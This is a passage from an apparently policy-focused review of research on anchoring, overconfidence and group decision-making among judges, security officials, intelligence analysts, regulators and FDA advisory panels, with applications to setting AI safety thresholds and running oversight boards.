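This is much stronger evidence of error than the British ratings, because a throw of the dice deserves no weight. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) puts the effect at 0.80 standard deviations in the dice experiment and 0.71 in the experiment with experienced judges and prosecutors. But only 52 lawyers took part in the first experiment and 39 professionals in the second. They were also sentencing a fictitious defendant, and the researchers made them evaluate the random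 number before they answered.

Englich reports that experienced judges anchored as strongly as junior lawyers and felt much more certain of their sentences. Her research also found that less artificial anchors influenced judges: a punishment suggested by a first-year computer science student, a journalist's question about whether the sentence would be above or below a given figure, and a spectator's shout of "Give him five years in jail!" However, Bystranowski and colleagues record one large effect (0.92) and one small one (0.16) from the research on hecklers.

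Prosecutors' demands also influenced defence lawyers, who asked for longer sentences when the prosecutor had done so and seemed unaware of the influence. Similarly, when a regulator invites critics to respond to a company's proposed safety limit, their counter-proposal may already have moved towards the company's figure. Englich suggests letting the defence speak before the prosecution, which would help defence lawyers form an independent view. It would also help with the judge only if the first number a judge hears counts for more than the last, which it may not.

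### Sentences in months, and awards under a cap

*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) again used hypothetical cases, but with a much larger group of more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges gave shorter sentences when they answered in months than when they answered in years. Their sentences also changed with the order in which they saw the criminal cases, and the damages they awarded changed when a plaintiff mentioned an award from a television court show.

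The result on months and years is particularly hard to defend as a sensible use of information, because twenty-four months and two years are the same punishment and a judge can learn nothing about the crime from the unit on the form.

Judges also awarded more compensation when they knew that the law capped it. Bystranowski and colleagues put this effect at 0.46 standard deviations among 112 Canadian judges and 0.95 among 58 American ones. Lawmakers usually introduce caps to keep awards down. A cap does prevent the largest awards, but it can raise those that would have been well below it. This increase need not reflect bias, because a judge may take the cap as a sign of what the legislature thinks a very serious injury is worth and scale the award accordingly.

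Rachlinski and colleagues draw the more radical conclusion that judges construct a sentence on the spot, partly from whatever reference points are available. Courts behave as if every case had a correct sentence, which judges measure with some error, much as psychologists assume that everyone has a true IQ which a test measures imperfectly. If Rachlinski and colleagues are right, removing judges' political and racial biases would not be enough to make sentences consistent.

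Anchoring does not make judges' decisions entirely arbitrary, since a judge influenced by a television show still gives a murderer a longer sentence than a shoplifter. In a post for The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Rachlinski and his co-authors argue that well-designed sentencing guidelines can limit the influence of irrelevant anchors, though the guidelines may create other problems. In effect, they recommend giving judges a better number, because judges will use some number anyway.

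### The combined evidence from courts

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions. About a quarter of the 8,549 participants were legal professionals, a category that included 244 law students. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations when researchers compared an anchor with no anchor, and 0.91 when they compared high and low anchors.

These averages are probably too high, because small studies with weak effects tend to go unpublished. Bystranowski and colleagues corrected for this with trim-and-fill, a method that estimates the missing results from a lopsided pattern in the published ones. They estimated that 14 effects were missing from each set, and adding them lowered the averages to 0.40 and 0.62, a cut of about a third. The corrected figures are still substantial, but they are rough, because trim-and-fill performs poorly when the true effect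 varies between settings, as it surely does here.

Expertise reduced anchoring only a little, if at all. In the comparison of high and low anchors, the average effect was 0.84 for professionals and 0.94 for laypeople, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Irrelevant anchors, such as awards in unrelated cases, had an effect of 0.72, compared with 1.08 for anchors that might carry some information because they came from a party to the case. Legal decision-makers seem to give more weight to numbers that may be informative, but irrelevant numbers still influence them.

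### Anchoring outside the laboratory

Englich cites two analyses of real court files in which judges' sentences closely followed prosecutors' demands. This pattern is consistent with anchoring but does not establish it, because some agreement is inevitable when the prosecutor and the judge have read the same file. Suppose that a prosecutor asks for 12 months in a serious case and 6 in a minor one, and that the judge gives 10 and 5. The sentences follow the demands perfectly, even if the judge would have given the same sentences without hearing either demand.

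Economic forecasts are a little easier to study than judges' sentences because they can later be compared with actual outcomes. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite Krause (2006) as evidence that anchoring affects the official macroeconomic forecasts used to manage the US economy. A forecaster who predicts 3% inflation after a year of 3% inflation may simply know that inflation changes slowly, but researchers can look for a pattern in the forecast errors. If forecasters give last year's figure the right weight, their errors should be unrelated to it. If they stay too close to it, their forecasts will tend to be too high after an unusually high year and too low after an unusually low one. Even a clear pattern of this kind would not prove anchoring, because officials may also stay close to an old figure to avoid the embarrassment of a large revision.

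Bushway and colleagues (2012) used errors in sentencing recommendations as something close to a natural experiment. Sentencing guidelines recommend a punishment based on facts such as the offence and the offender's record, but the people who work out the recommendation sometimes miscalculate. Similar offenders can therefore come before a judge with different recommended sentences. The study found that these mistakes affected the sentences judges imposed. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI, lists the study as evidence consistent with anchoring.

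If the mistakes were effectively random, the study shows that the recommended number changes real sentences, which a vignette cannot show. It does not show that the judges reasoned badly. If the correct recommendation is 24 months but a slip turns it into 36, a judge who trusts the guidelines and gives 34 months is using them roughly as intended, and whoever did the calculation is responsible for the mistake. To demonstrate anchoring, researchers would need cases in which a judge knew that the number was wrong and moved towards it anyway, but courts normally correct such errors when they notice them.

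The same difficulty affects almost every field study of government. The numbers officials see at work are rarely random, and usually come from guidelines, precedents, last year's budget or expert advice. These all exist to influence officials, and researchers rarely know how much influence each one deserved. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a further complication in connection with risk predictions. A judge's sentence also reflects aims such as retribution and deterrence, so researchers cannot infer the judge's estimate of risk directly from it.

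Judges also reject some of the numbers they are given. Many American courts use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. In the first randomised trial in a real court, judges who saw the software's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, though they would have made some of the same decisions anyway. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see the recommendations.

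This evidence somewhat weakens the strongest claims about anchoring. Judges setting bail choose among a few broad options, such as release or a cash bond, so an anchor may change a judge's estimate of risk without changing the decision, just as the doctors' estimates changed but their choice of treatment did not.

### From a sentence to a safety threshold

Choosing a safety threshold is like passing sentence in that there is no correct figure to look up, and the decision-maker has to turn facts and values into a number, often after an interested party has proposed one. A developer that proposes an acceptable failure rate for its own safety tests is in much the same position as a prosecutor who proposes a nine-month sentence. The experiments on judges give good reason to expect that the developer's figure would affect what an individual official first writes down, even if the official distrusts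 the developer.

It is much less clear that the effect would survive until the final rule. The participants in these experiments worked alone on a short written case. An agency can spend months on a threshold, commission its own tests and hear from several parties with different figures in mind. The effects of competing proposals might cancel out, but the legal studies do not settle this. In comparisons with people who saw no anchor, the main anchor had a smaller effect when there was also a rival number (0.40 standard deviations instead of 0.63). In comparisons of high and low anchors, it had a larger effect (1.18 instead of 0.84). Few studies included a rival number, and they differed in other ways.

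A distorted threshold also applies to every developer until someone changes it, whereas a sentence distorted by a prosecutor's demand affects one defendant, and the next prosecutor may err in the other direction. But officials can partly check a proposed threshold by counting how many existing models it would cover and how many of those have failed other safety tests, while no such count would show a judge the right sentence for a twelfth theft.

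The reply deadline, like a threshold, is a rule that applies to many cases, but the comparison is weakened because most participants had probably never set one and an unsuitable answer would have had no consequences for them. The performance rating may be more useful. An inspector who scores a developer's safety practices every year on a form that shows last year's score is doing almost exactly what the British employees did. Leaving the old score off the form until the inspector has written down a new one would take little effort, and the inspector could still consider the old score afterwards.

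## Overconfidence and its record among officials

Officials who avoid anchoring can still be overconfident. A minister told that a model is "almost certainly" safe will probably act on the stated confidence as much as on the conclusion, so it matters whether the things officials call almost certain nearly always turn out to be true. The evidence on officials' overconfidence is mixed. Security officials answering a quick survey were badly overconfident, while intelligence analysts making real forecasts were somewhat underconfident. Training that reduces one error can make the other worse.

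### Three errors with one name

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy pointed out that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance or control over events. Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to others. Overprecision is being too sure of one's beliefs, for example by giving ranges that are too narrow or probabilities that are too extreme.

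A person can make any one of these errors without the other two. Suppose an inspector takes a ten-question test on safety rules every month and predicts her score beforehand. Over ten months she scores 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9, an average of 6, and her colleagues also average 6.

- If she always predicts 6 for herself and for her colleagues, but is 90% sure that her own score will be between 5 and 7, her only error is overprecision. The range contains her score in six months out of ten, when it should do so in nine.
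- If she predicts 8 for herself and for her colleagues, and admits that her score could be anything from 3 to 10, she overestimates her performance. She does not place herself above anyone, and her range is wide enough.
- If she predicts 6 for herself and 4 for her colleagues, with the same wide range, she only overplaces herself.

Moore and Healy measured all three errors in 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University, who each took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions. Before and after each quiz, participants gave a probability for every possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. The researchers allowed for the fact that some people really are better than others:

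overplacement = (expected own score − expected score of the other person) − (actual own score − actual score of the other person)

| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but wrongly thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have only a rough idea of their own scores and know even less about others' scores. Someone who expects to score 5 and then struggles through a very hard quiz might lower her estimate for herself to 2, but her estimate for others only to 3. If everyone actually scored 1, she has overestimated her own score and wrongly placed herself below others, although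 she revised both estimates in a sensible direction.

Overprecision did not reverse between easy and hard quizzes, and participants' ranges for the score were too narrow on both. By their own probabilities, the ranges should have contained the score about 90% of the time, but they contained it 73% of the time. The theory does not explain this result.

If the pattern holds outside trivia quizzes, an agency that has just begun the hard task of evaluating advanced AI models might overrate its own evaluations and still assume that other agencies do them better. Telling its staff that they are "overconfident" would then be right about how they judge their own work but wrong about how they compare it with other agencies' work.

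### Nearly 1,900 security officials

The largest test of officials, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), examined overprecision in 63,130 judgements by 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were students at four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College, which train officers of about colonel's rank and their civilian counterparts. About 73% were serving in the military. In most classes more than nine in ten students took part, which limits self-selection.

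Between 2015 and 2023, the officials each judged how likely 30 to 40 statements were to be true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed certainty, answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All 19 classes were overconfident, and the results were similar for men and women and for soldiers and civilians.

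The Brier score shows what this cost them. For every 100 statements that officials rated at 90%, 57 were true, with a squared gap of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 each, and 43 were false, with a squared gap of 0.9² = 0.81 each. The average is

0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.354

If the officials had said 57% for the same statements, the average would have been

0.57 × 0.43² + 0.43 × 0.57² = 0.245

The difference, 0.109, is the square of the gap between 90% and 57%. Even 0.245 is barely better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything, so the officials knew almost nothing about the statements they felt 90% sure of. Their overconfidence added the 0.109, which made their score worse than if they had answered 50% each time.

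Across all their numerical answers, the officials' average score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgement.

Officials were also overconfident when they expressed their certainty in words. In a separate set of answers, they chose from terms that the US intelligence agencies recommend, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. They were even more overconfident in their forecasts than in their judgements of fact, although this may be because the forecasts were harder.

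The officials' careers did not seem to make them less overconfident. When 775 people recruited online took one of the same surveys, they were about as overconfident as the officials. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did much better. Events to which they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the officials. This comparison is loose because the volunteers answered different questions.

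### A tendency to say yes

The officials overestimated by 33 percentage points when they said a statement was 90% likely to be true, but underestimated by only 22 points when they said 10%. They seemed to believe false statements more readily than they disbelieved true ones. This could have been an accident of wording, since a survey of mostly false statements would produce the same pattern.

Friedman therefore ran an experiment in which half of the participants judged the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half judged the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of them. People may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or they may tend to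 agree with whatever statement they are given.

Nobody has tried this with AI safety, but it would be easy to do. An agency may get a more favourable answer if it asks its reviewers "How likely is it that these safeguards are adequate?" than if it asks "How likely is it that these safeguards are inadequate?" To check, it could put each question to half of the reviewers. If the first group answers 75% on average and the second answers 35%, the two averages are inconsistent because they add up to 110%, and neither group could have noticed this alone.

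### How far the survey reaches

Officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, so Friedman treats their answers as a record of their intuitions, which are only one input to policy. He argues that intuitions still matter because first impressions tend to influence later analysis, and because senior officials often decide without much analysis. His example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when members of the Bush administration assumed that the US military could easily stabilise the country and made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks.

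The choice of questions is a more serious limitation than Friedman allows. Moore and Healy describe a school of psychologists who attribute much of the overconfidence in the literature to how researchers pick their questions. People learn from experience which clues to trust, and a survey full of surprising facts will make those clues look less reliable than they are. Friedman obtained similar results with almost any subset of his 250 or more questions, so a few trick questions can't explain his findings. But nobody drew the questions at random from the judgements officials make at work, so the survey as a whole may have been harder than those judgements.

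This affects his advice that officials who think an outcome is likely should treat its chances as closer to 60% than to 90%. That would have been excellent advice for this survey, but an engineer who has inspected 500 similar systems and is 90% sure about the next one should not lower that estimate to 60% just because colonels did badly on questions about oil exports and refugees.

### What two minutes of training achieved

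Friedman also tested a remedy that took officials about two minutes. At the start of the survey, he gave 689 randomly chosen officials a short text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. The text included a graph of the earlier results. Another 643 officials took the survey without it.

The group that read the text had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. The difference of 0.017 is about a quarter of a standard deviation and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

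The text helped almost entirely by making the officials more cautious. The average distance between an answer and 50% fell from 28 percentage points to 23, equivalent to saying 73% instead of 78%. Friedman estimates that this shift accounts for 91% of the gain. The officials did not become better at telling true statements from false ones.

Two minutes is very little time to spend for a measurable improvement, but the trained officials' average score was still worse than 0.25. They also took the survey immediately after reading the text, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted a week. They had learned from the text which way to adjust their confidence, so, as with the British public employees who had to explain why an anchor was too high, it is hard to separate better judgement from following a hint. Here, at least, the questions had correct answers, and the hint brought people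 closer to them. It helped because the officials were overconfident, and the same text would have worsened the scores of people who were not.

### Real forecasts that were too timid

Some officials are not overconfident. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from reports produced by a Canadian government intelligence unit between 2005 and 2011. As part of their normal work, 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote the forecasts for senior officials. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. Experts from outside the unit later recorded what had happened.

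The analysts did very well. In 94% of cases, they had put the probability above 50% for an event that happened, or at 50% or below for one that didn't. Their average Brier score was 0.074. Their main fault was underconfidence, as their probabilities were on average about 8 percentage points less extreme than the results justified.

The underconfidence was greater for harder forecasts than for easier ones (a median of 11 points against 4), although people are usually overconfident on hard questions. It was also greater for the forecasts that mattered most to policy.

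Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability made the analysts cautious. An analyst has to defend each forecast to a manager and may have to answer for it if it is wrong, whereas people surveyed at a staff college face no consequences for a bad answer. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary accountability, so they could not test it. Managers and often colleagues also reviewed the forecasts, so the forecasts do not reflect the analysts' judgement alone. The review may have removed overconfidence that a quick survey of the same analysts would have found.

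The response scale is another possible cause. The analysts chose from nine values, with none between 90% and 100%, so an analyst who believed that an event was 96% likely but was unwilling to claim certainty had to write 90%. An article about the study, published in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, makes the related point that it is difficult to be overconfident when you are right most of the time.

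*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, examined a larger set of forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored, and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. It also found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the good results. Easy topics could matter because someone who forecasts every month that a stable government will survive the month will have a very good record. The first study left out about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers because they were too loosely worded for anyone to say clearly whether they had come true. When Mandel and Barnes put these back with partial scores, the average Brier score rose only to 0.090.

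Other studies of real intelligence judgements have found mixed results. According to Friedman, Nicholas Miller found that 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US intelligence estimates were overconfident at first and improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner studied 99 forecasts by US analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

An AI regulator's formal risk assessment, which colleagues review and a manager signs, is more like the Canadian reports than Friedman's survey. An official's answer to a sudden question from a minister is more like the survey. The Canadian analysts' record is a reason not to assume that a careful agency will be overconfident. But they were specialists forecasting familiar kinds of event in regions they knew well, and few people have comparable experience of dangerous AI models, so their record does not show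 that a new AI agency will be as accurate.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

If an organisation knows that its forecasts are consistently too timid or too bold, it can adjust them before anyone uses them. Mandel and Barnes did this with the formula

adjusted probability = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

where *f* is the original forecast and *a* sets the strength of the correction. A value of *a* above 1 makes forecasts more extreme, and a value below 1 moves them towards 50%. The best value for the Canadian forecasts was 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92%. Friedman's officials would have needed a value well below 1.

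Because the unit used a fixed scale, the researchers then rounded each result to the nearest value on it. Forecasts of 75% became 90%, and forecasts of 90% became 100%. The correction reduced the average departure from perfect calibration from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The researchers chose it using the same forecasts on which they tested it, so it would probably do worse on new ones. They warn other organisations not to copy it without first studying their own records.

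This correction is dangerous for decisions about AI risk because it turns a 10% forecast into 0%. The calibration figures don't show the danger, because few of the events in ordinary forecasts at that level happen, so the loss of accuracy over many forecasts is small. In the earlier example, delaying a release is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm exceeds 2%, so a forecast of 10% justifies delay and a forecast of 0% does not. If the true probability is 4%, the 0% forecast is two points closer to it than the 10% forecast but leads to the wrong decision. An agency that corrects its forecasts of serious harm should never round them to zero.

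### When training makes things worse

Mandel and Tetlock argued in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018) that intelligence agencies warn their staff about overconfidence without checking whether the staff are overconfident. They predicted that such warnings would mostly make people less confident in general, and so replace overconfidence with underconfidence. At the time this was a hypothesis drawn from research on accountability.

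Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, studied seventy Canadian intelligence analysts who took a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. The course taught them to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why, and to test their confidence with imaginary bets. For example, an analyst who says she is 80% sure considers whether she would rather win $1,000 if her answer is right or win it on a wheel with an 80% chance of paying out. If she prefers the wheel, she is less sure than she said. The course also gave the analysts repeated tests with feedback.

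About a week before the course and a few days after it, the analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities. In one task they gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true figure. In the other they judged whether one city was larger than another and stated how confident they were.

Before the course, the analysts were overconfident about their ranges and underconfident about their comparisons, even though both tasks drew on the same kind of knowledge. Afterwards they gave better ranges but were even more underconfident about their comparisons. Their average bias across the two tasks fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but much of that improvement came from overconfidence on one task cancelling out underconfidence on the other.

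Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered the analysts' confidence and did not teach them to recognise when they were likely to be right. This may be because the course covered overconfidence much more than underconfidence. The study had no comparison group that skipped the course, so practice with the questions could account for some of the change. However, practice alone would not obviously make people's confidence less accurate on the easier task.

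The result also makes it hard to describe officials as overconfident in general, because the same people, answering questions on the same subject in the same week, erred in the opposite direction when the form of the question changed. An AI agency that wants to train its staff should first collect a few hundred of their judgements, in the form they use at work, to find out which way they err. Friedman's procedure, including individual feedback, took about twenty minutes for each class.

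Regular feedback may matter more than a single course. Kelly and Mandel note that weather forecasters and experienced bridge players, who quickly learn whether they were right, are very well calibrated. Overconfidence is common among doctors and among company executives forecasting the market. AI officials could get similar feedback on short-term forecasts, such as whether a developer will report an incident within the year.

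### Polish regulators

Unlike security officials and intelligence analysts, the officials tested in *Implications of behavioural economics for public regulation* (Szkudlarek, 2025) regulate companies. The study included 107 officials at Poland's telecommunications regulator, 157 at its energy regulator and 102 people who did not work in regulation. Around the turn of 2023, participants made choices in invented scenarios.

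Szkudlarek measured overconfidence by asking participants to rate their competence in regulation and then answer questions about it. He counted people as overconfident if they rated themselves above average and answered incorrectly.

| | Telecoms regulator | Energy regulator | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves above average | 55.1% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Answered incorrectly | 89.7% | 72.6% | 93.1% |
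| Both, so counted as overconfident | 44.9% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Preferred no decision to an uncertain one | 55.1% | 35.0% | 16.7% |

The third row is very weak evidence that regulators are far more overconfident than ordinary people. The outsiders had never worked in regulation and none claimed above-average competence in it, so none could count as overconfident, however badly they answered. To compare the groups fairly, Szkudlarek would have needed to ask the outsiders about their own occupations as well.

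The regulators who rated themselves above average may have been right. Nearly all of them are above average compared with the general public. Even among colleagues, 38.9% of regulators could easily be above average, and so could 55.1% if a few very weak colleagues pull the average down.

In the regulators' favour, the officials who rated themselves above average did know more than their colleagues, though many still knew less than they thought. Converted back into numbers of people, the percentages imply that only 11 of the 107 telecoms officials avoided an incorrect answer, and that all 11 had rated themselves above average. At the energy regulator, 24 of the 61 who rated themselves above average avoided one, compared with 19 of the other 96.

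The comparison between the two agencies is sounder because both groups had the same opportunity to rate themselves highly. The telecoms officials were overconfident about twice as often as the energy officials. Szkudlarek's experiment cannot show why, and the agencies may differ in training, recruitment or workload.

The last row of the table comes from a separate scenario, in which participants could make a decision with uncertain consequences or make none. More than half of the telecoms officials preferred no decision, against one in six outsiders. Szkudlarek calls this a status quo effect, but it could equally be deliberate caution, since a regulator learns at work that companies will challenge a bad decision, while an outsider imagining the job has nothing to lose. The regulators were also more likely than the outsiders to choose the less risky of two options with the same average result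 (69% and 78%, against 47%). But when the choice was between a certain loss and an even chance of losing twice as much or nothing, about three-quarters of the officials at each agency took the gamble.

The agency with more overconfident officials was therefore also more inclined to do nothing. An official who is too sure of her own knowledge can prefer to leave a rule alone, perhaps because she is sure it is adequate, so overconfidence need not lead to rash action. AI models change within months, so an unwarranted belief that last year's rule still works could be as harmful as a reckless new rule. Szkudlarek's figures do not show whether the same individuals were both overconfident and inactive.

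### Confidence and the choice of technology

None of these studies connects officials' confidence to a choice they face at work. Donald Moynihan and Stéphane Lavertu came closer in *Cognitive Biases in Governing* (2012), which used a national survey of local election officials in the United States to study why some favoured electronic voting machines.

Those officials favoured the machines partly because they saw more advantages in them. But officials who were overconfident in their own judgement were also more likely to favour them, even after Moynihan and Lavertu controlled for the benefits and costs that the officials perceived. So were officials with a general faith in technology. Officials also tended to overvalue the equipment they already had.

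This is probably the closest case to an AI regulator deciding whether to rely on an automated tool for monitoring developers. Like the election officials, the regulator would be choosing a complicated product that it did not build and cannot fully inspect. But the survey does not show that overconfidence caused the preference. Officials might instead have become more confident after their counties bought the machines and held several elections without trouble.

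## Boards, committees and standards bodies

The officials, judges and analysts described so far mostly gave their answers alone. Important decisions about AI usually involve a group, such as a board overseeing a release, an expert panel advising a regulator or a committee drafting a standard. The evidence on individuals would matter much less if groups reliably cancelled their members' errors. Whether they do depends largely on whether the members make different mistakes.

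### What averaging can remove

The earlier division of error into bias and scatter also shows how much a larger panel helps. Suppose that *n* people each estimate a percentage and average their answers. If they share an error of *b*, and their personal errors are independent with a standard deviation of *s*, then

expected squared error = *b*² + *s*²/*n*

With *s* at 12 percentage points, the typical error (the square root of that figure) is as follows.

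| Members | Typical error, no shared error | Typical error, shared error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 11.7 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| 36 | 2.0 | 10.2 |

With a shared error, 36 people are only about a third more accurate than one person, instead of six times as accurate, and adding members cannot bring the error below 10 points. The panel will also look more reliable than it is, because another 36 people with the same shared error would give almost the same wrong answer.

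A management proposal can easily create an error of this size. Suppose a safety filter misses 22% of harmful requests, and the directors' own estimates would have averaged 22%. Before they meet, they all read a management paper that puts the figure at 2% without good reason. If each director moves halfway towards that figure, their average estimate falls to 12%. The British public employees who rated a subordinate showed an anchoring index of 0.46, so moving halfway is not an extreme assumption.

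The first speaker can have a similar effect without any paper. For example, five directors might privately put the risk of a serious incident at 30%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%, an average of 14%. They speak in turn, and each director after the first gives a figure halfway between her own view and the average of the figures already given. If the director who believes 30% speaks first, the five figures are 30%, 20%, 17.5%, 16.3% and 15.5%, and the average is 19.8%. If she speaks last, the average is 12%. Her opinion has a weight of 49% in the first average and 10% in the second.

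Taking account of colleagues' views is often sensible, but the later directors here mistakenly count the first one's view several times, once from her and again through everyone she has influenced. Delphi studies are one way to avoid this, because experts give their first answers anonymously and separately.

### Experiments on groups

Laboratory experiments confirm that discussion reduces anchoring on some questions, but not on those that matter most for AI policy. Meub and Proeger (2016), in *Are groups 'less behavioral'?*, found that groups anchored less than individuals on questions of fact, though they still anchored. On probability estimates and prices, groups were as biased as individuals.

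A likely reason is that someone who knows a fact can often convince the others, whereas nobody can show them which probability is right. A committee might therefore correct a wrong figure for the computation used to train a model, because one member can look it up. Members cannot check an estimate of the chance that the model will cause a disaster in the same way.

De Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu (2018), in *The anchoring-bias in groups*, examined whether an anchor affects a group's decision by distorting what members tell each other, for example by leading them to mention only facts that fit the number, or by changing each member's own preference before the discussion has properly begun. Across three studies, they found evidence that anchors change individual preferences, but none that they distort what members share. If that holds for boards, even a fair and thorough discussion starts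 after the anchor has influenced the directors, so it would be better to hold back management's figure until they have written down their own.

Groups anchored less when they had to account for how they reached their decision. This is more encouraging than the experiment on doctors, in which accountability made no difference, although the tasks were too different for a close comparison. Cooperative groups were susceptible to anchoring, but competition between members reduced it. A standards committee with delegates from rival companies may therefore resist a proposed number better than a friendly board, but rivals also have reasons to withhold useful information.

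The broadest test of whether groups correct their members concerns foreign policy. Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large group experiments on biases that can make conflict more likely:

- reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it;
- intentionality bias, a readiness to assume that harm was deliberate;
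- a willingness to gamble in order to avoid a certain loss, which the Polish regulators also showed.

The groups were just as biased as individuals. Neither giving a group a leader nor letting its members decide as equals significantly reduced the bias. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. These results fit the formula above, because a bias that members share does not cancel out in a group, even if their backgrounds differ.

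The participants were not cabinet ministers, and none of the three biases is anchoring or overconfidence, so the study cannot show that those errors persist in an AI committee. But it does undermine the assumption that a committee is enough to correct bias. Reactive devaluation could matter directly to AI regulators, since an agency that distrusts a developer might undervalue a sound safety proposal because of who wrote it. The agency would then move away from the developer's figure, which is the opposite of anchoring.

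### Drug panels and the order of voting

In difficult cases, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether new drugs and medical devices are safe and effective enough to sell. These committees are probably the closest established equivalent to a panel that advises on the release of an AI model. Members used to vote aloud in turn, explaining their votes as they went. Since 1 August 2007, they have voted simultaneously by pressing buttons and explained their votes afterwards.

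Voting order affects how much the agency can learn from a vote. Suppose that each of five experts has a 60% chance of being right about a drug. If they vote independently, the majority is right 68% of the time, and a unanimous verdict is right 88% of the time. If the other four follow the first, the panel is always unanimous and right 60% of the time. An official who sees a five-to-none vote cannot tell whether the experts voted independently or followed the first.

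Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change in procedure to estimate how often the experts followed each other. About half were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and about 9% of the votes cast in turn were of this kind. The second figure is much lower because these experts switch only when earlier votes contradict their assessment, and the first voter has nobody to follow. Temporary members were more prone to following earlier votes than standing members. The estimates come from a statistical model of how experts vote, since nobody can observe an expert's private opinion directly.

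*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* proposes a further explanation, based on transcripts of 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016. Members who expect to hear their colleagues' votes have less reason to question them beforehand. After the change, members put more of their questions to each other (9.9% of all questions, up from 8.0%), shared the speaking time more equally and covered a wider range of topics. The researchers measured that range with software that places words with similar meanings close together, then calculated how widely each meeting's words were spread.

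| | Voting in turn | Voting at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that ended in a unanimous vote | 45% | 26% |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn | 6 of 70 | 5 of 145 |
| Drugs that later received a first boxed warning | 14 of 43 | 6 of 68 |
| Drugs whose existing boxed warning became stricter | 6 of 27 | 14 of 77 |

After adjusting for differences between the meetings, the researchers estimated that unanimity fell from 44.5% to 32.1% and attributed about half of this fall to the wider discussions. The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they had not simply become stricter.

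The evidence for better decisions is weaker than the evidence for more disagreement. Every committee switched on the same day, so none kept the old procedure for comparison, and Congress gave the FDA new powers over drug safety in September 2007. The difference in withdrawals could easily be due to chance, and the raw counts do not adjust for newer drugs having been on sale for less time.

The fall in first boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a US drug label, is unlikely to be due to chance. But judging by the counts, 53% of the later drugs already had such a warning when they went on sale, compared with 39% of the earlier ones. If the FDA had become quicker to attach warnings at approval, fewer drugs would have needed one afterwards, whatever the committees did.

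Simultaneous voting also does not change the order in which members speak. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on the FDA's heart-device panel between 1997 and 2005. Seating determined the speaking order, and members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted at once. Early speakers may therefore have shaped the majority view before anyone voted, as in the example of the five directors. However, if the FDA tended to seat people with unusual expertise at one end, their different opinions could produce the same pattern.

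An AI agency could adopt simultaneous voting at almost no cost. To address the effects of speaking order too, it could collect a written judgement from each expert before the discussion and compare those judgements with the final vote.

### Overconfident chief executives

A board faces a different problem from an expert panel because one person usually controls most of the information the board receives. If the chief executive is overconfident, the directors may all start from the same overly optimistic account.

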